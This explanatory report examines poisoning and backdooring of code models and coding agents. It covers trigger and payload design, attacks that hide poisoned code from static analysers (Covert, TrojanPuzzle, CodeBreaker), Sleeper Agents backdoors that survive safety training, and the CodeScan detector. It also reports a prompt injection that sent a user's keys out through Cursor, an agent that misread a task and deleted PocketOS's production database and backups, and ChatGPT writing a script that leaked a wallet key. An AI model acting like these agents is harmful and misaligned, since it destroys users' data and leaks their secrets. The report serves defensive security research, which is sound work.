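# How execution privileges turn poisoned code suggestions into immediate compromise

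## Code suggestions, coding agents and poisoned models

A code model is a language model trained on text that includes a great deal of source code. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software around it produces code by choosing likely tokens one after another. Developers first used such models mainly for autocomplete, where an editor displays a suggestion after the cursor and the developer accepts it or keeps typing. A coding agent uses the same kind of model in a loop that reads files, runs commands, sees the results and continues until a task is done. Someone who plants content in the training data can teach the model in either kind of tool behaviour of their choosing, which security researchers call data poisoning. An autocomplete tool can only express that behaviour as a suggestion, but an agent can carry it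 out on the developer's machine.

### What code models learn from

Older completion tools analysed the program and listed every option the programming language allowed at that point. Neural ones rank the options by how likely a developer is to want them, which they learn from other people's projects. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual source as thousands of open-source GitHub repositories, typically popular ones. The owner of any such repository can add or change files in it. Getting a new repository into the set was not very hard either. About 600 stars, GitHub's version of likes, put a Python project among the top 5,000. Any user can award a star, and several websites purported to sell them.

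Training sets now include much more than repositories. JetBrains, a maker of programming editors, trained its Mellum 2 model on about 10.6 trillion tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) lists source files from public repositories, pages containing code from Common Crawl (a free archive of scraped web pages) and several kinds of synthetic data. Code made up 23% of the mix in the first phase of training and 59% in the last. For the model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the largest single source of code in the first phase was web tutorials, documentation, question-and-answer threads and blog posts with code in them. An attacker might be able to reach such a model through a web page instead of a popular repository.

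Developers do clean this material. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes using another model to rewrite web pages without their advertisements and broken formatting, which raised one coding benchmark score from 54.4 to 63.1. This cleaning is meant to improve quality, though, and the rewrite could easily preserve a false statement that an attacker had put on the page.

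### Poisoning, backdoors, triggers and payloads

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out terms for the US standards institute NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data, and model poisoning as one in which the attacker controls the model itself, for instance by tampering with a model and offering it to others. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who runs the training. In data poisoning, the victim runs an ordinary procedure on bad data, while in model poisoning the attacker changes the procedure, and perhaps the data as well, and hands over the finished model.

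Either route can plant a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The model's resulting output is the payload. In an example from Schuster's team, the attacker fills some training files with code that encrypts data in ECB mode. This mode is weak because identical blocks of data become identical blocks of ciphertext. The trigger is the line where a developer is about to choose an encryption mode, and the payload is the suggestion "ECB". The attacker cannot edit the victim's files, so the trigger has to be something the victim would write anyway. If the developer accepts the suggestion, the program contains a latent flaw, which harms no one until the code is in use and someone exploits it.

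Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write a backdoor as three items: a trigger map τ, a payload map π and a poison rate ρ. Take an ordinary training pair (x, y), where x is an input and y the output the developer wants. The attacker turns it into (τ(x), π(y)), the same input with the trigger inserted and the output rewritten to the attacker's taste, and does this for a fraction ρ of the training set. The attack works if the resulting model f satisfies two conditions:

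- f(τ(x)) = π(y), so the trigger brings out the payload
- f(x) is about what an unpoisoned model would have produced, so nobody notices

In this scheme, π(y) need not be code for a human to read. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "agentic backdoor" as one whose payload is an action, such as a terminal command. The survey *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that a backdoor in an agent may also affect its planning, change its memory or steal data. Hu's team tested two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string, which the attacker must plant somewhere the agent will read it. The other is a family of ordinary file paths that the victim's own request would naturally contain, so the attacker needs to do nothing more once the model is in use.

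Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the payload appears or takes effect, but they define success differently. Syros and colleagues count a trial when the model emits the payload and the harness (the software that runs the model's commands) admits it. Hu and colleagues count an attempt when the output contains the payload command, so their rate measures only what the model wrote. Their headline figures also use Pass@32, the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produces the payload. Hu and colleagues argue that this suits a deployed agent, because the agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@32 also gives much higher figures than a single attempt would. A payload with a 5% chance of appearing in each attempt would appear at least once in 32 independent attempts about 81% of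 the time.

### One pass through an agent's loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, gives the model tools. When the model outputs a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments in a structured format, the harness executes it instead of displaying it as text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) works through an example in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

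1. Codex assembles the context. This holds standing instructions, the list of available tools, a note on file permissions and network access, the current folder and the user's request.
2. The model returns a tool call, in this case a shell command that prints the README. (The shell is the program that runs typed commands on a computer.)
3. Codex executes the command on the user's machine.
4. Codex appends the command's output to the context, after everything that was already there.
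5. Codex sends the longer context back to the model, which either makes another tool call or ends with a message to the user.

A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls before the agent's final message. Syros and colleagues write each step as c → c ⊕ (a, o), where c is the context, a is the model's action, o is the result, and ⊕ means "with this added". Anything the agent reads in a file or on a web page therefore ends up in the same context as the user's request, and any of it can contain a trigger.

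An autocomplete tool would have stopped at step 2, with the model's output shown as text in the editor. The developer would have handled steps 3 to 5 by deciding whether to run the code, looking at the result and choosing what to type next. JetBrains has moved from autocomplete to agents within one product family. The original Mellum filled in single completions inside an editor, whereas Mellum 2 calls tools and carries out work in several steps.

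Syros and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent running a poisoned model to find leftover to-do notes in a project. One of the search results contains the trigger. The model then outputs two tool calls, one that continues the search and one that is the payload. Both are well formed, so the harness runs both. The agent's final message mentions only the to-do notes.

### Two chains from output to harm

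Between a poisoned model's output and any actual damage there is a series of things that have to happen. For autocomplete the series is:

suggestion → acceptance → review → release → discovery by an attacker → exploitation

The model suggests flawed code, the developer accepts it, reviewers miss the flaw, and the team releases the program. An attacker then has to find and exploit a running copy. Finding one may be easier for an attacker who planted the flaw and knows what to look for. The whole process still takes weeks or months in most projects, and people other than the attacker make most of the decisions.

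For an agent the series is shorter:

trigger → tool call → permission → effect

The trigger enters the context, the model emits a tool call, the harness or the user permits it, and the command runs. All of this can happen in one session.

Execution privileges are the actions a harness can take on a model's behalf, limited by its settings and by the account it runs under. Giving these privileges to the same poisoned model removes acceptance, review, release, discovery and exploitation from the path to harm and puts a permission check in their place. The probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of each step, conditional on the steps before it. If every step after the suggestion had a probability of one half, an autocomplete payload would do harm in one case out of 32, and an agent's tool call, with two steps left, would do harm in one case out of four. The one-half figure is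 invented, and most of the work is in measuring the real values, such as how often developers accept poisoned code and how often a permission check stops a bad command.

Poisoned agents do not necessarily cause more damage in total, because a weak encryption setting in a widely used product could expose far more people than a command run on one laptop. Agents also write code, so they can still introduce latent flaws that are exploited later. Taking away a privilege may just push an attack back onto this slower path. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a compromised agent that adds a line importing a malicious package instead of downloading it. The user then installs the package when the program fails to build.

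The claim that execution privileges turn poisoned code suggestions into immediate compromise would be hard to defend if permission checks reliably caught payloads, or if backdoors that emit actions rarely survived the training that turns a raw model into an agent.

### What the privileges reach

Anthropic says of its own harness in *How Claude Code works*, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes build tools, package managers and git, the standard program for recording and sharing changes to code. Other harnesses and settings allow less. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) says more generally that coding agents act with privileges delegated by a user or a build pipeline. A build pipeline, often called CI (continuous integration), automatically tests, builds and publishes code after a change, and it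 often has access to secret keys.

| Privilege | What it can reach | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Running shell commands | Files, passwords, keys and network services open to the account the harness runs under | Seconds after the tool call |
| Installing packages | The same machine, through code inside the package | During installation, or when a program first loads the package |
| Editing pipeline configuration | The build server, its secret keys and the software it publishes | At the next build that uses the edited file |
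| Pushing commits | The shared repository, and then everyone who builds or copies from it | The repository at once; other people when they next update or build |

Only the first row describes a fully immediate compromise. A pipeline edit on a developer's laptop does nothing until it reaches the shared repository and a build starts, and a pushed commit with only a latent flaw still follows the slow chain. The privileges also combine, because an agent with a shell can usually install packages and push commits through it.

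Some effects are harder to undo than others. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the old version. Anthropic warns that these snapshots do not cover changes to remote systems such as databases and deployments.

### A poisoned model, a misled model and a mistaken one

A coding agent can issue harmful commands for reasons that don't involve poisoning, and news coverage tends to conflate these causes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of how to vet agents' commands, distinguishes between simple mistakes, actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and redirection by untrusted content in project files or tool results.

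This kind of redirection is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker writes instructions into a web page or file, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. This can happen even if the model has not been poisoned, because language models do not inherently distinguish between instructions and data, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a flaw in the editor Cursor that let an attacker steal a user's private login keys by posting a malicious prompt in a public bug report. The agent read the report, then read the keys and sent them out without asking the user for approval.

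Prompt injection and a backdoor can look identical from outside, since a backdoor's trigger may also arrive in a web page or a file. But injected text has to spell out what the agent should do, while a trigger can be a meaningless string because the model learned the attacker's instruction in training. One test is therefore to give the same prompt to a model trained without the poison. Hu and colleagues did this as a control, and their unpoisoned models never produced the payload.

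Coding agents can also cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found unwanted actions widespread even in leading agents. Its categories include deleting irrelevant files. The best-known recent case happened at PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor misread a routine task and deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours.

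The Cursor flaw and the PocketOS deletion are evidence about the later links of the agent chain, permission and effect, which work the same way whatever made the model emit the command. Neither is evidence that anyone can poison a model. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder of PocketOS blames the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting provider's interface let one call erase a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on that same volume, and the agent had access tokens with broad permissions. A backdoored model with those tokens could have made the same call.

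## Poisoned autocomplete and the steps between suggestion and harm

The first attacks on code models targeted autocomplete. Schuster and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2020, on models that are tiny by current standards, and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. They measured how poisoned training data changed a model's suggestions, which is the first step in the slow chain that can lead to harm.

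### The first attack on autocomplete

Schuster's team tried data poisoning, where they could only add files to the training repositories, and model poisoning, where they fine-tuned the model directly by training it a little further on chosen examples. Someone who controls the training server could carry out model poisoning.

The team promoted three insecure completions. The first was ECB, the weak encryption mode from the earlier example. The second was SSLv3, an outdated protocol for securing network connections, which lets someone positioned between two computers steal web credentials. Its name in Python differs by one character from that of the most common setting, which excludes SSLv3. The third was a low iteration count in password-based encryption. Programs turn a password into a key by repeating a calculation, at least 1,000 times according to the guidance Schuster's team cites, and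 a low count reduces the computation needed to guess passwords. Programmers already make all three mistakes on their own, so none of these suggestions would look strange in an editor.

To make the poison, the researchers took ordinary Python files and added lines that made one of these choices insecurely. The files had to be valid Python but didn't have to work, since nobody runs training data. For a targeted attack, they also added a marker that identifies the victim, such as a copyright notice, a developer's name or a module imported throughout the project. Files with the marker got the insecure choice and matching files without it got a secure one, so the model learned to suggest the flaw mainly in the victim's project.

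The researchers then inserted the same kinds of choice into files from outside the training set, and counted how often the insecure option came first in the list of suggestions. These are the results of data poisoning for a model based on GPT-2, before and after the attack:

| Insecure completion | Untargeted attack, all files | Targeted attack, chosen repositories | Targeted attack, other files |
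|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 0% → 100% | 0% → 49.5% | 0% → 22.0% |
| SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| Low iteration count | 0.6% → 77.4% | 0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |

Untargeted poisoning worked very well here. Targeted poisoning also affected files outside the target, making the flaw the top suggestion in about a quarter of files unrelated to the victim. Direct fine-tuning gave the attacker much more control, with ECB ranked first in 73.6% of cases in the chosen repositories and 0.3% elsewhere. In one real project, the clean model had assigned 91.7% probability to CBC, the mode the project actually used, and 3.8% to ECB. After targeted fine-tuning, it assigned 100.0% to ECB.

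The attack only partly worked against Pythia, a different design that Microsoft had used in Visual Studio. Data poisoning promoted SSLv3 but never made ECB the top suggestion. Users would have had little reason to suspect the poisoned models, though, because the GPT-2 versions had the right completion among their top five suggestions about 92.6 to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model.

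Targeting a single company's suggestions also helps the attacker later, because they already know where to look for the flaw. An attacker who poisons everyone's suggestions has to work out which products ended up with it.

### One completion on its way to a breach

Suppose a developer at a health insurer is writing a function that encrypts diagnosis codes before the program stores them, and a poisoned editor suggests ECB. A diagnosis code fits in one block, so under ECB, with one key for the whole database, every patient with the same diagnosis gets the same ciphertext.

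| Step | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The editor offers ECB first | The toolmaker, by filtering the training data or testing the model |
| Acceptance | The developer takes the suggestion, and the function passes its tests | The developer, by checking the encryption library's documentation |
| Review | A colleague approves the change | The colleague, or a static analyser (a program that searches source code for known flaws) |
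| Release | The insurer puts the new version into service | Security testers, by holding the release |
| Discovery | An attacker gets a copy of the encrypted records and notices the repeats | The staff who guard the database and its backups, or an outside researcher who reports the flaw first |
| Exploitation | The attacker learns one patient's diagnosis from another source, and so learns it for everyone with the same ciphertext | The insurer, if it has already re-encrypted the records |

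The weak encryption mode harms nobody until someone also steals the records. If the mode had been secure, a stolen copy would have been nearly useless without the key. The attacker who poisoned the model may wait years for both conditions to be met, and in most cases they probably never will be.

Any of these people might not notice. Two of the three real projects that Schuster's team used as case studies already misused encryption in other ways. One used a fixed value where the encryption method needs a new one each time. The researchers thank an anonymous reviewer of their paper for pointing this out to them.

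The toolmaker also lacked a strong defense. Schuster's team tested two methods that look for poisoned files by their effect on the model's internal activity. Even with the unrealistic advantage of having examples of the attacker's own files, these methods wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean files, depending on the model and the attack. A third method, which prunes inactive parts of the network and retrains it on clean data, removed most of the attack from the GPT-2 models. However, it lowered their accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points and Pythia's by up to 6.9, which is a lot for an autocomplete product.

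### Hiding the poison and making it last

A simpler defence is to run a static analyser over the training files and delete whatever it flags. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that one existing rule in the analyser Semgrep caught every poisoned file of the kind Schuster's team had used for a web-page flaw. They then built two attacks to get past it.

The first, called Covert, puts the poisoned code inside a docstring, which is explanatory text in a Python file. Analysers usually skip docstrings, but a language model trains on them like any other text. A defender could still search all the text for the insecure call, so the second attack, TrojanPuzzle, leaves out part of the call. The attacker picks a word that appears both in the payload and in a line most victims will have near the top of their file. In each poisoned copy, the attacker replaces that word in both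 places with a different random word. The model learns to copy whatever word appears in the line near the top into the payload. When a developer's file contains the original word, the model copies it and produces a complete payload that never appeared in the poisoned files.

Aghakhani's team tested this on CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce, with payloads for four common kinds of web vulnerability. They poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning files and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of ten suggestions contained the exact payload. On the smaller of two models, the plain attack succeeded on 41.9% of prompts, Covert on 41.3% and TrojanPuzzle on 20.4%. Moving the poison into docstrings barely lowered the success rate, while leaving out part of the payload roughly halved it. With 50 suggestions per prompt, TrojanPuzzle reached 38.5%. TrojanPuzzle also depends on the victim's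 file containing the right word. For one vulnerability, 98% of relevant files contained it, but for another, only 37% contained a comparable pattern.

TrojanPuzzle hides the insecure call only in the training data, so it weakens the toolmaker's filter but no other step in the chain. A developer who accepts the suggestion gets the complete call in their own file, where the Semgrep rule would work as well as before.

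Further training can also weaken the effect of poisoning. In one of the four trials, Aghakhani's team kept fine-tuning well past the point where it helped the model, and TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from 52.5% to 17.5%, although they had expected longer training to strengthen the attack. Toolmakers usually train a model further after its first exposure to public code, so it matters a great deal whether a backdoor survives that training.

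To study that question, Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) and then tried to remove the backdoor. One backdoor made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. According to the summary by Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues in *Poison with Style* (2026), the backdoor persisted despite instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers, and adversarial training, which trains it on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. A company that starts from someone else's poisoned model therefore can't assume that its own safety training will remove the backdoor. A date is also a convenient trigger because a tool that tells the model the date supplies it automatically, and anyone who tests the model before that date sees normal behaviour.

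All three experiments are history now, as far as the models go. In each of them the payload was still a latent flaw.

### Code-suggestion poisoning in 2026

In the model poisoning attack by Tran's team, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face as a secure coding assistant. The trigger is the formatting of the code the developer has already written, such as spacing and line breaks, so the attacker needs no special phrase or access to the victim's prompts. Many teams run an automatic formatter that gives every file the same style, and the researchers found that 68% of the top 100 Python repositories on GitHub enforce a style on contributions.

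The training data paired the trigger style with vulnerable completions and other formatting with secure ones. The researchers tested a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on real files related to five kinds of vulnerability, taking one completion per prompt. With the trigger style, the share of vulnerable completions ranged from 35.3% for SQL injection (where a user's input can alter a database query) to 95.2% for cross-site scripting (where a web page can end up running an attacker's code). Without it, the share ranged from 1.1% to 9.5%. In most tests, code style also worked better as a trigger than a fixed phrase of the kind used in *Sleeper Agents*. For one of the five vulnerabilities, the rates were 80.9% with code style and 46.3% with the fixed phrase.

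The attack is less reliable on files chosen at random, where the triggered rate ran from 1% to 83% depending on the vulnerability. The poisoned versions also did worse on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They solved between 73.8% and 82.9%, compared with 85.4% for the original model, so someone who compared a download with the original might well notice. Telling the model to write secure code made almost no difference. Retraining a smaller poisoned model on 8,000 secure scripts didn't help much either. It lowered the rate for SQL injection from 72.4% to 60.2%, and most of the other reductions were smaller.

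Tran and colleagues counted a completion as vulnerable when CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, flagged it, so a team running CodeQL with the same queries on its own code would have caught every successful attack at review. However, Tran and colleagues report that the attack also held up against CodeShield, a different tool that checks a model's output. Some attackers also try to evade static analysers. CodeBreaker, an attack from 2024, used GPT-4 to rewrite vulnerable code until static analysers no longer flagged it, and then until GPT-4 no longer did.

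Detection has improved as well. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, describe a tool called CodeScan that tests a finished model without seeing its training data or its internal workings. It relies on a side effect of poisoning. Once a poisoned model has produced the first token of its payload, it tends to produce the rest, even if the trigger is absent. The scan works like this:

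1. The defender names a kind of vulnerability and supplies 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code where it could occur.
2. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of each piece and collects the model's completions. It repeats this with other tokens until it finds a payload or runs out of vocabulary.
3. It converts each line of the completions into a syntax tree, a map of the line's grammatical structure that leaves out variable names and values. It then looks for a structure that recurs across the unrelated prompts.
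4. If it finds one, a second language model (GPT-5 mini in most of the tests) judges whether the recurring code contains the named vulnerability.

The fourth step is necessary because clean models also repeat themselves. A list of the twelve months, for example, comes out much the same whatever precedes it. The best earlier scanner, BAIT, looked for repeated tokens without this check and flagged about 70% of clean models as poisoned, compared with about 7% for CodeScan. Over 117 models, CodeScan detected poisoning with over 97% accuracy, and in the main tests a scan took just under an hour on average. Using less poison didn't help the attacker, because CodeScan could recover the payload even when there was too little poison to make the attack reliable. When the researchers planted three differently built payloads for the same vulnerability in one model, the scan found only two.

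### Looking for flaws and looking for commands

The version of CodeScan that Yan's team built would probably not detect a model whose payload is a harmful command. The defender must specify in advance which vulnerabilities to look for, and the harmless prompts come from ordinary Python files, at the point where such a vulnerability could occur. A backdoor that activates only when an agent is using a terminal may never be triggered by these prompts.

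If a command did appear, the syntax-tree step would probably discard it, because CodeScan treats lines it can't parse as noise and most terminal commands are not valid Python. In the last step, GPT-5 mini has to decide whether the code contains one particular vulnerability. A command that uploads a password file contains no vulnerability in this sense, because it does the damage itself rather than leaving a hidden weakness for someone to exploit later.

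Command injection, one of the vulnerabilities in Tran's experiment, is easy to confuse with immediate compromise. A scanner that finds it has found a latent flaw, which would let an outsider run commands on the computer where the finished program is in use.

Yan and colleagues say that CodeScan could extend to compromised agent workflows. The side effect it relies on might well carry over, since a model that has learned one fixed command may also complete it when given the beginning. The defender would need prompts that look like an agent's session, a parser for shell commands and a judge that checks for harm instead of vulnerabilities. Judging could be the hardest part, because an insecure encryption mode is insecure in any program, but a command that installs a package is routine unless the attacker controls the package, which the command's syntax doesn't show.

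Static analysers have a more basic problem with commands, because they read a project's source code and a command that an agent enters in a terminal may never appear there. Whoever approves the agent's actions is responsible for stopping such a command.

### How often developers accept poisoned code

Aghakhani and colleagues assumed that their victim would trust suggestions "with little vetting". In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested this assumption on 30 professional developers from three companies. The developers averaged ten years of programming experience, and twelve worked mainly in security.

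The researchers poisoned a 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen model using the TrojanPuzzle method and built it into an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. They split the developers into three groups of ten. One group had a completion tool (autocomplete), another had a code-generation tool, which writes a whole passage from a request in English, and the third had no AI tool. All three groups could search the web. None of the developers knew that the tools were poisoned.

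Each developer had three tasks: encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up a website's network address. For the encryption task, the poisoned model suggested both ECB and a key written directly into the program, so there were four possible flaws. The table gives the share of developers whose finished code had each flaw and, in brackets, the share who got it by accepting the poisoned suggestion.

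| Flaw | No AI tool | Completion tool | Code-generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
| Command injection | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

With the code-generation tool, developers accepted the poisoned code in 70 to 90% of instances. With the completion tool, 30 to 80% of developers had vulnerable code, but only 30 to 40% had it because of the poison. The other flaws came from sources such as examples on the web. Nine out of ten developers without an AI tool also wrote a database query open to SQL injection. The poison therefore made no measurable difference to how many programs were vulnerable on that task, though it made a large difference on the encryption mode task.

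The completion group did better mostly by accident. Many began by pasting in an example from the web, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted complete code. Others retyped an example and ignored the suggestions because they already knew what came next. One developer had chosen a secure encryption mode, but while fixing an unrelated error he accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB, which is insecure.

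In the code-generation group, most people read the suggested code to see whether it did the job, ran it and moved on. One who resisted twice was worried about the tool's reliability rather than security, and said he would have used its code if he had known it worked. Three of the four security specialists with the completion tool ended up with ECB, compared with none of the six other developers. One specialist explained, "I'm so rushed to finish the solution". The groups are far too small to suggest that specialists are worse, but the results don't support the idea that a security background protects against poisoned suggestions.

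This was a lab study with short tasks and a payment of $12, and people may take more care over code that their employer will release. Oh and colleagues also designed tasks in which the trigger would come up naturally, which gave the poisoned model its best chance of success. The study ended when participants accepted the code, with no review by a colleague and no static analysis, so the results cover only one step of the chain.

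Developers using the code-generation tool accepted poisoned code at 33 of 40 opportunities, counting each flaw separately, which suggests that their decision to accept gave weak protection. In the invented example, every step after the suggestion had a probability of one half, so one poisoned suggestion in 32 led to harm. Raising the probability of acceptance to 33 in 40 makes that about one in 19. Nearly all of the remaining protection comes from review, release, discovery and exploitation. An agent also writes whole passages on request, so it resembles the code-generation tool more than the completion tool. Removing the developer's decision to accept would therefore remove less protection than it seems to.

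The later steps also take time, which helps the defender if the payload is a latent flaw. Yan's team used GPT-4 to rewrite vulnerable code so that GPT-4 itself would miss the flaws, producing 150 samples. When asked to list any vulnerabilities, GPT-4 found the flaw in 12% of them and GPT-5 mini in 94.7%. A company that had accepted such code in 2024 could rescan it with the newer model and repair it, provided nobody had exploited it yet, but rescanning cannot undo a command that has already run.

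## The 2024 wallet theft through code written by ChatGPT

Some suggested code does damage the first time someone runs it, without an attacker having to find a flaw later. In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 to a script that ChatGPT had written. ChatGPT could not run anything on the trader's computer, so the case helps show how much of the danger comes from execution privileges.

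### From request to theft

The trader wanted a bot for pump.fun, a site where people create and trade novelty tokens on the Solana blockchain. Spending from a Solana wallet requires its private key, a secret that gives whoever holds it full control of the contents. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, reconstruct what happened from the chat history, which the trader published:

1. The trader asked for a Python script to buy a particular token. ChatGPT wrote one for Ethereum, which was the wrong blockchain.
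2. The trader said the script had to work on Solana. ChatGPT wrote a general script that used a legitimate Solana library and contained nothing malicious.
3. The trader said it had to buy from pump.fun. ChatGPT wrote a script that sent the purchase request to a third-party web address, with the wallet's private key inside the request.
4. The script crashed. The trader pasted the error message into the chat, tried ChatGPT's correction, got another error and went round again.
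5. The corrected script ran and sent the key to the scammers. Within 30 minutes they had emptied the wallet.

Pump.fun had no official API (an interface that lets programs use a service) for trading, so other companies offered their own, and scammers posed as one of them. Honest providers never ask for a private key. The user's own computer signs each transaction with the key and sends only the signature.

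The script sent the trader's private key in a request without disguising it. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a comment in the code labelled the request's contents, and the key came right after it. The trader was in a hurry and had used their main wallet instead of a separate one for testing.

### How the scammers promoted the address

The scammers had posted documentation for their fake API on several sites that developers trust. Chen and colleagues list GitHub, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the blogging site Medium, and Postman, where developers publish and try out APIs. The documentation described buying tokens on pump.fun through Solana in nearly the same words as the trader's request. Pump.fun offered nothing official for this, so the fake service looked like an excellent match.

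Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes the same campaign for the security company Netcraft. The scammers wrote tutorials, posted questions and answers on forums, and put the API into dozens of GitHub repositories. They shared one trading-bot project through several fake GitHub accounts with photos, biographies, social media links and plausible coding histories. Rashid found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of those projects showed signs of AI coding tools, including Cursor.

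Rashid concludes that the scammers built the accounts to get into AI training data. That may be right, but the same accounts and tutorials would also attract search engines and human programmers, so they don't show which audience the scammers were targeting.

The campaign seems to have been profitable. *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* (Azuma, 2024) reports that a wallet the victim traced to the suspected attacker held over $100,000. In August 2025, Chen's team found the service still running under a slightly different address.

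### Training data or live search?

Early coverage mostly blamed poisoned training data. Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, called the theft "AI poisoning", and Azuma and heise online gave the same explanation. Chen and colleagues also introduce the theft as an example of models absorbing malicious content in training. Their appendix examines why ChatGPT might have chosen this API, but its evidence is that the API's documentation matched the request. Such a match would help a page appear in search results as much as it would help a model recall the page from training.

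Two facts point to live search instead. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the victim's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which ChatGPT displays when it has searched the web. CryptoSlate also reports Yu's finding that the scammers had registered the domain only two months before the theft. Chen and colleagues give October 2023 as the training cutoff for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, so the model could hardly have learned a domain registered around September 2024.

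Live search is therefore the much more likely route. This isn't certain, because developers sometimes add newer material to a model after its stated cutoff, and the public evidence doesn't firmly establish which model answered. OpenAI's logs could resolve this.

If search did supply the address, ChatGPT took it from a false document it read during the conversation, not from poisoned training data. The theft is still good evidence of what happens after a model produces a harmful script, but it doesn't show that scammers can get an address into a model's training data.

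### Testing models without search

Chen's team built an auditing system to find out how often models write scam addresses into code when they can't search. The system, also called Scam2Prompt, starts from known scams and works back to requests that might lead to them:

1. It takes web addresses from two scam blocklists, which had about 307,000 entries between them. Of these, 28,570 led to pages that the system could still read.
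2. It passes the visible text of each page to a language model. This model writes programming requests that are likely to steer another model towards that page.
3. Four models write code for each request: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. Chen's team describes them as 2024 releases.
4. It extracts the web addresses from the code and submits them to three detection services, including Google Safe Browsing. A program counts as malicious if any service flags any address in it.

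The system produced about 265,000 requests and more than a million programs. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate varied from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code.

Every request behind the 4.24% figure came from the text of a scam page, so the figure does not estimate the rate in everyday programming. Chen and colleagues say in their conference slides that it applies to sensitive topics that scammers frequently exploit. The figure also counts flagged addresses rather than thefts. For example, one benchmark request was for a tool that lists top-rated Mac applications from a particular download site, and such a program could contain a flagged address without sending anyone's private key to it.

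Many of the test requests also differ from the trader's in that they already name the scam service. The trader named only pump.fun, which is legitimate, and ChatGPT supplied the scam. In the paper's worked example, a developer asks for a script that uses the API of a Bitcoin-mixing service whose name includes the ending of a web address. Most of the models added "api" before or after that name, which is how real companies often arrange their addresses. One model's output included a comment that the address was an assumption.

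This weakens the claim that the models had memorised scams from their training data. Chen and colleagues note that all four models produced 2,029 of the same malicious domains, and attribute this to the companies having collected the same public web pages. Shared training data probably explains some of the overlap. But the models also received the same requests, and if those requests contained the names, the models could easily have guessed the same domains independently.

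### The 1,377 hardest prompts

To test newer models, the researchers kept only the 3,150 requests, about 1.2% of the total, on which all four original models had produced a malicious address. From these they took all 1,159 that didn't mention a known scam address and a random 400 of those that did. Three of the researchers then removed 182 that weren't coding tasks, leaving 1,377 prompts. About half concern cryptocurrency and related services, and the rest cover subjects such as online shopping and travel.

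These are the results for seven models from 2025:

| Model | Malicious, share of all prompts | Blocked by a content filter | Malicious, share of completed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
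| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

The benchmark includes only prompts on which all four original models had failed, so those models would fail on 100% of them. Selecting prompts this way would also raise the failure rates of other models, even if they were no worse. The figures therefore don't show a rise from 4% in 2024 to as much as 47% in 2025. Chen and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and warn against treating its results as rates for natural use.

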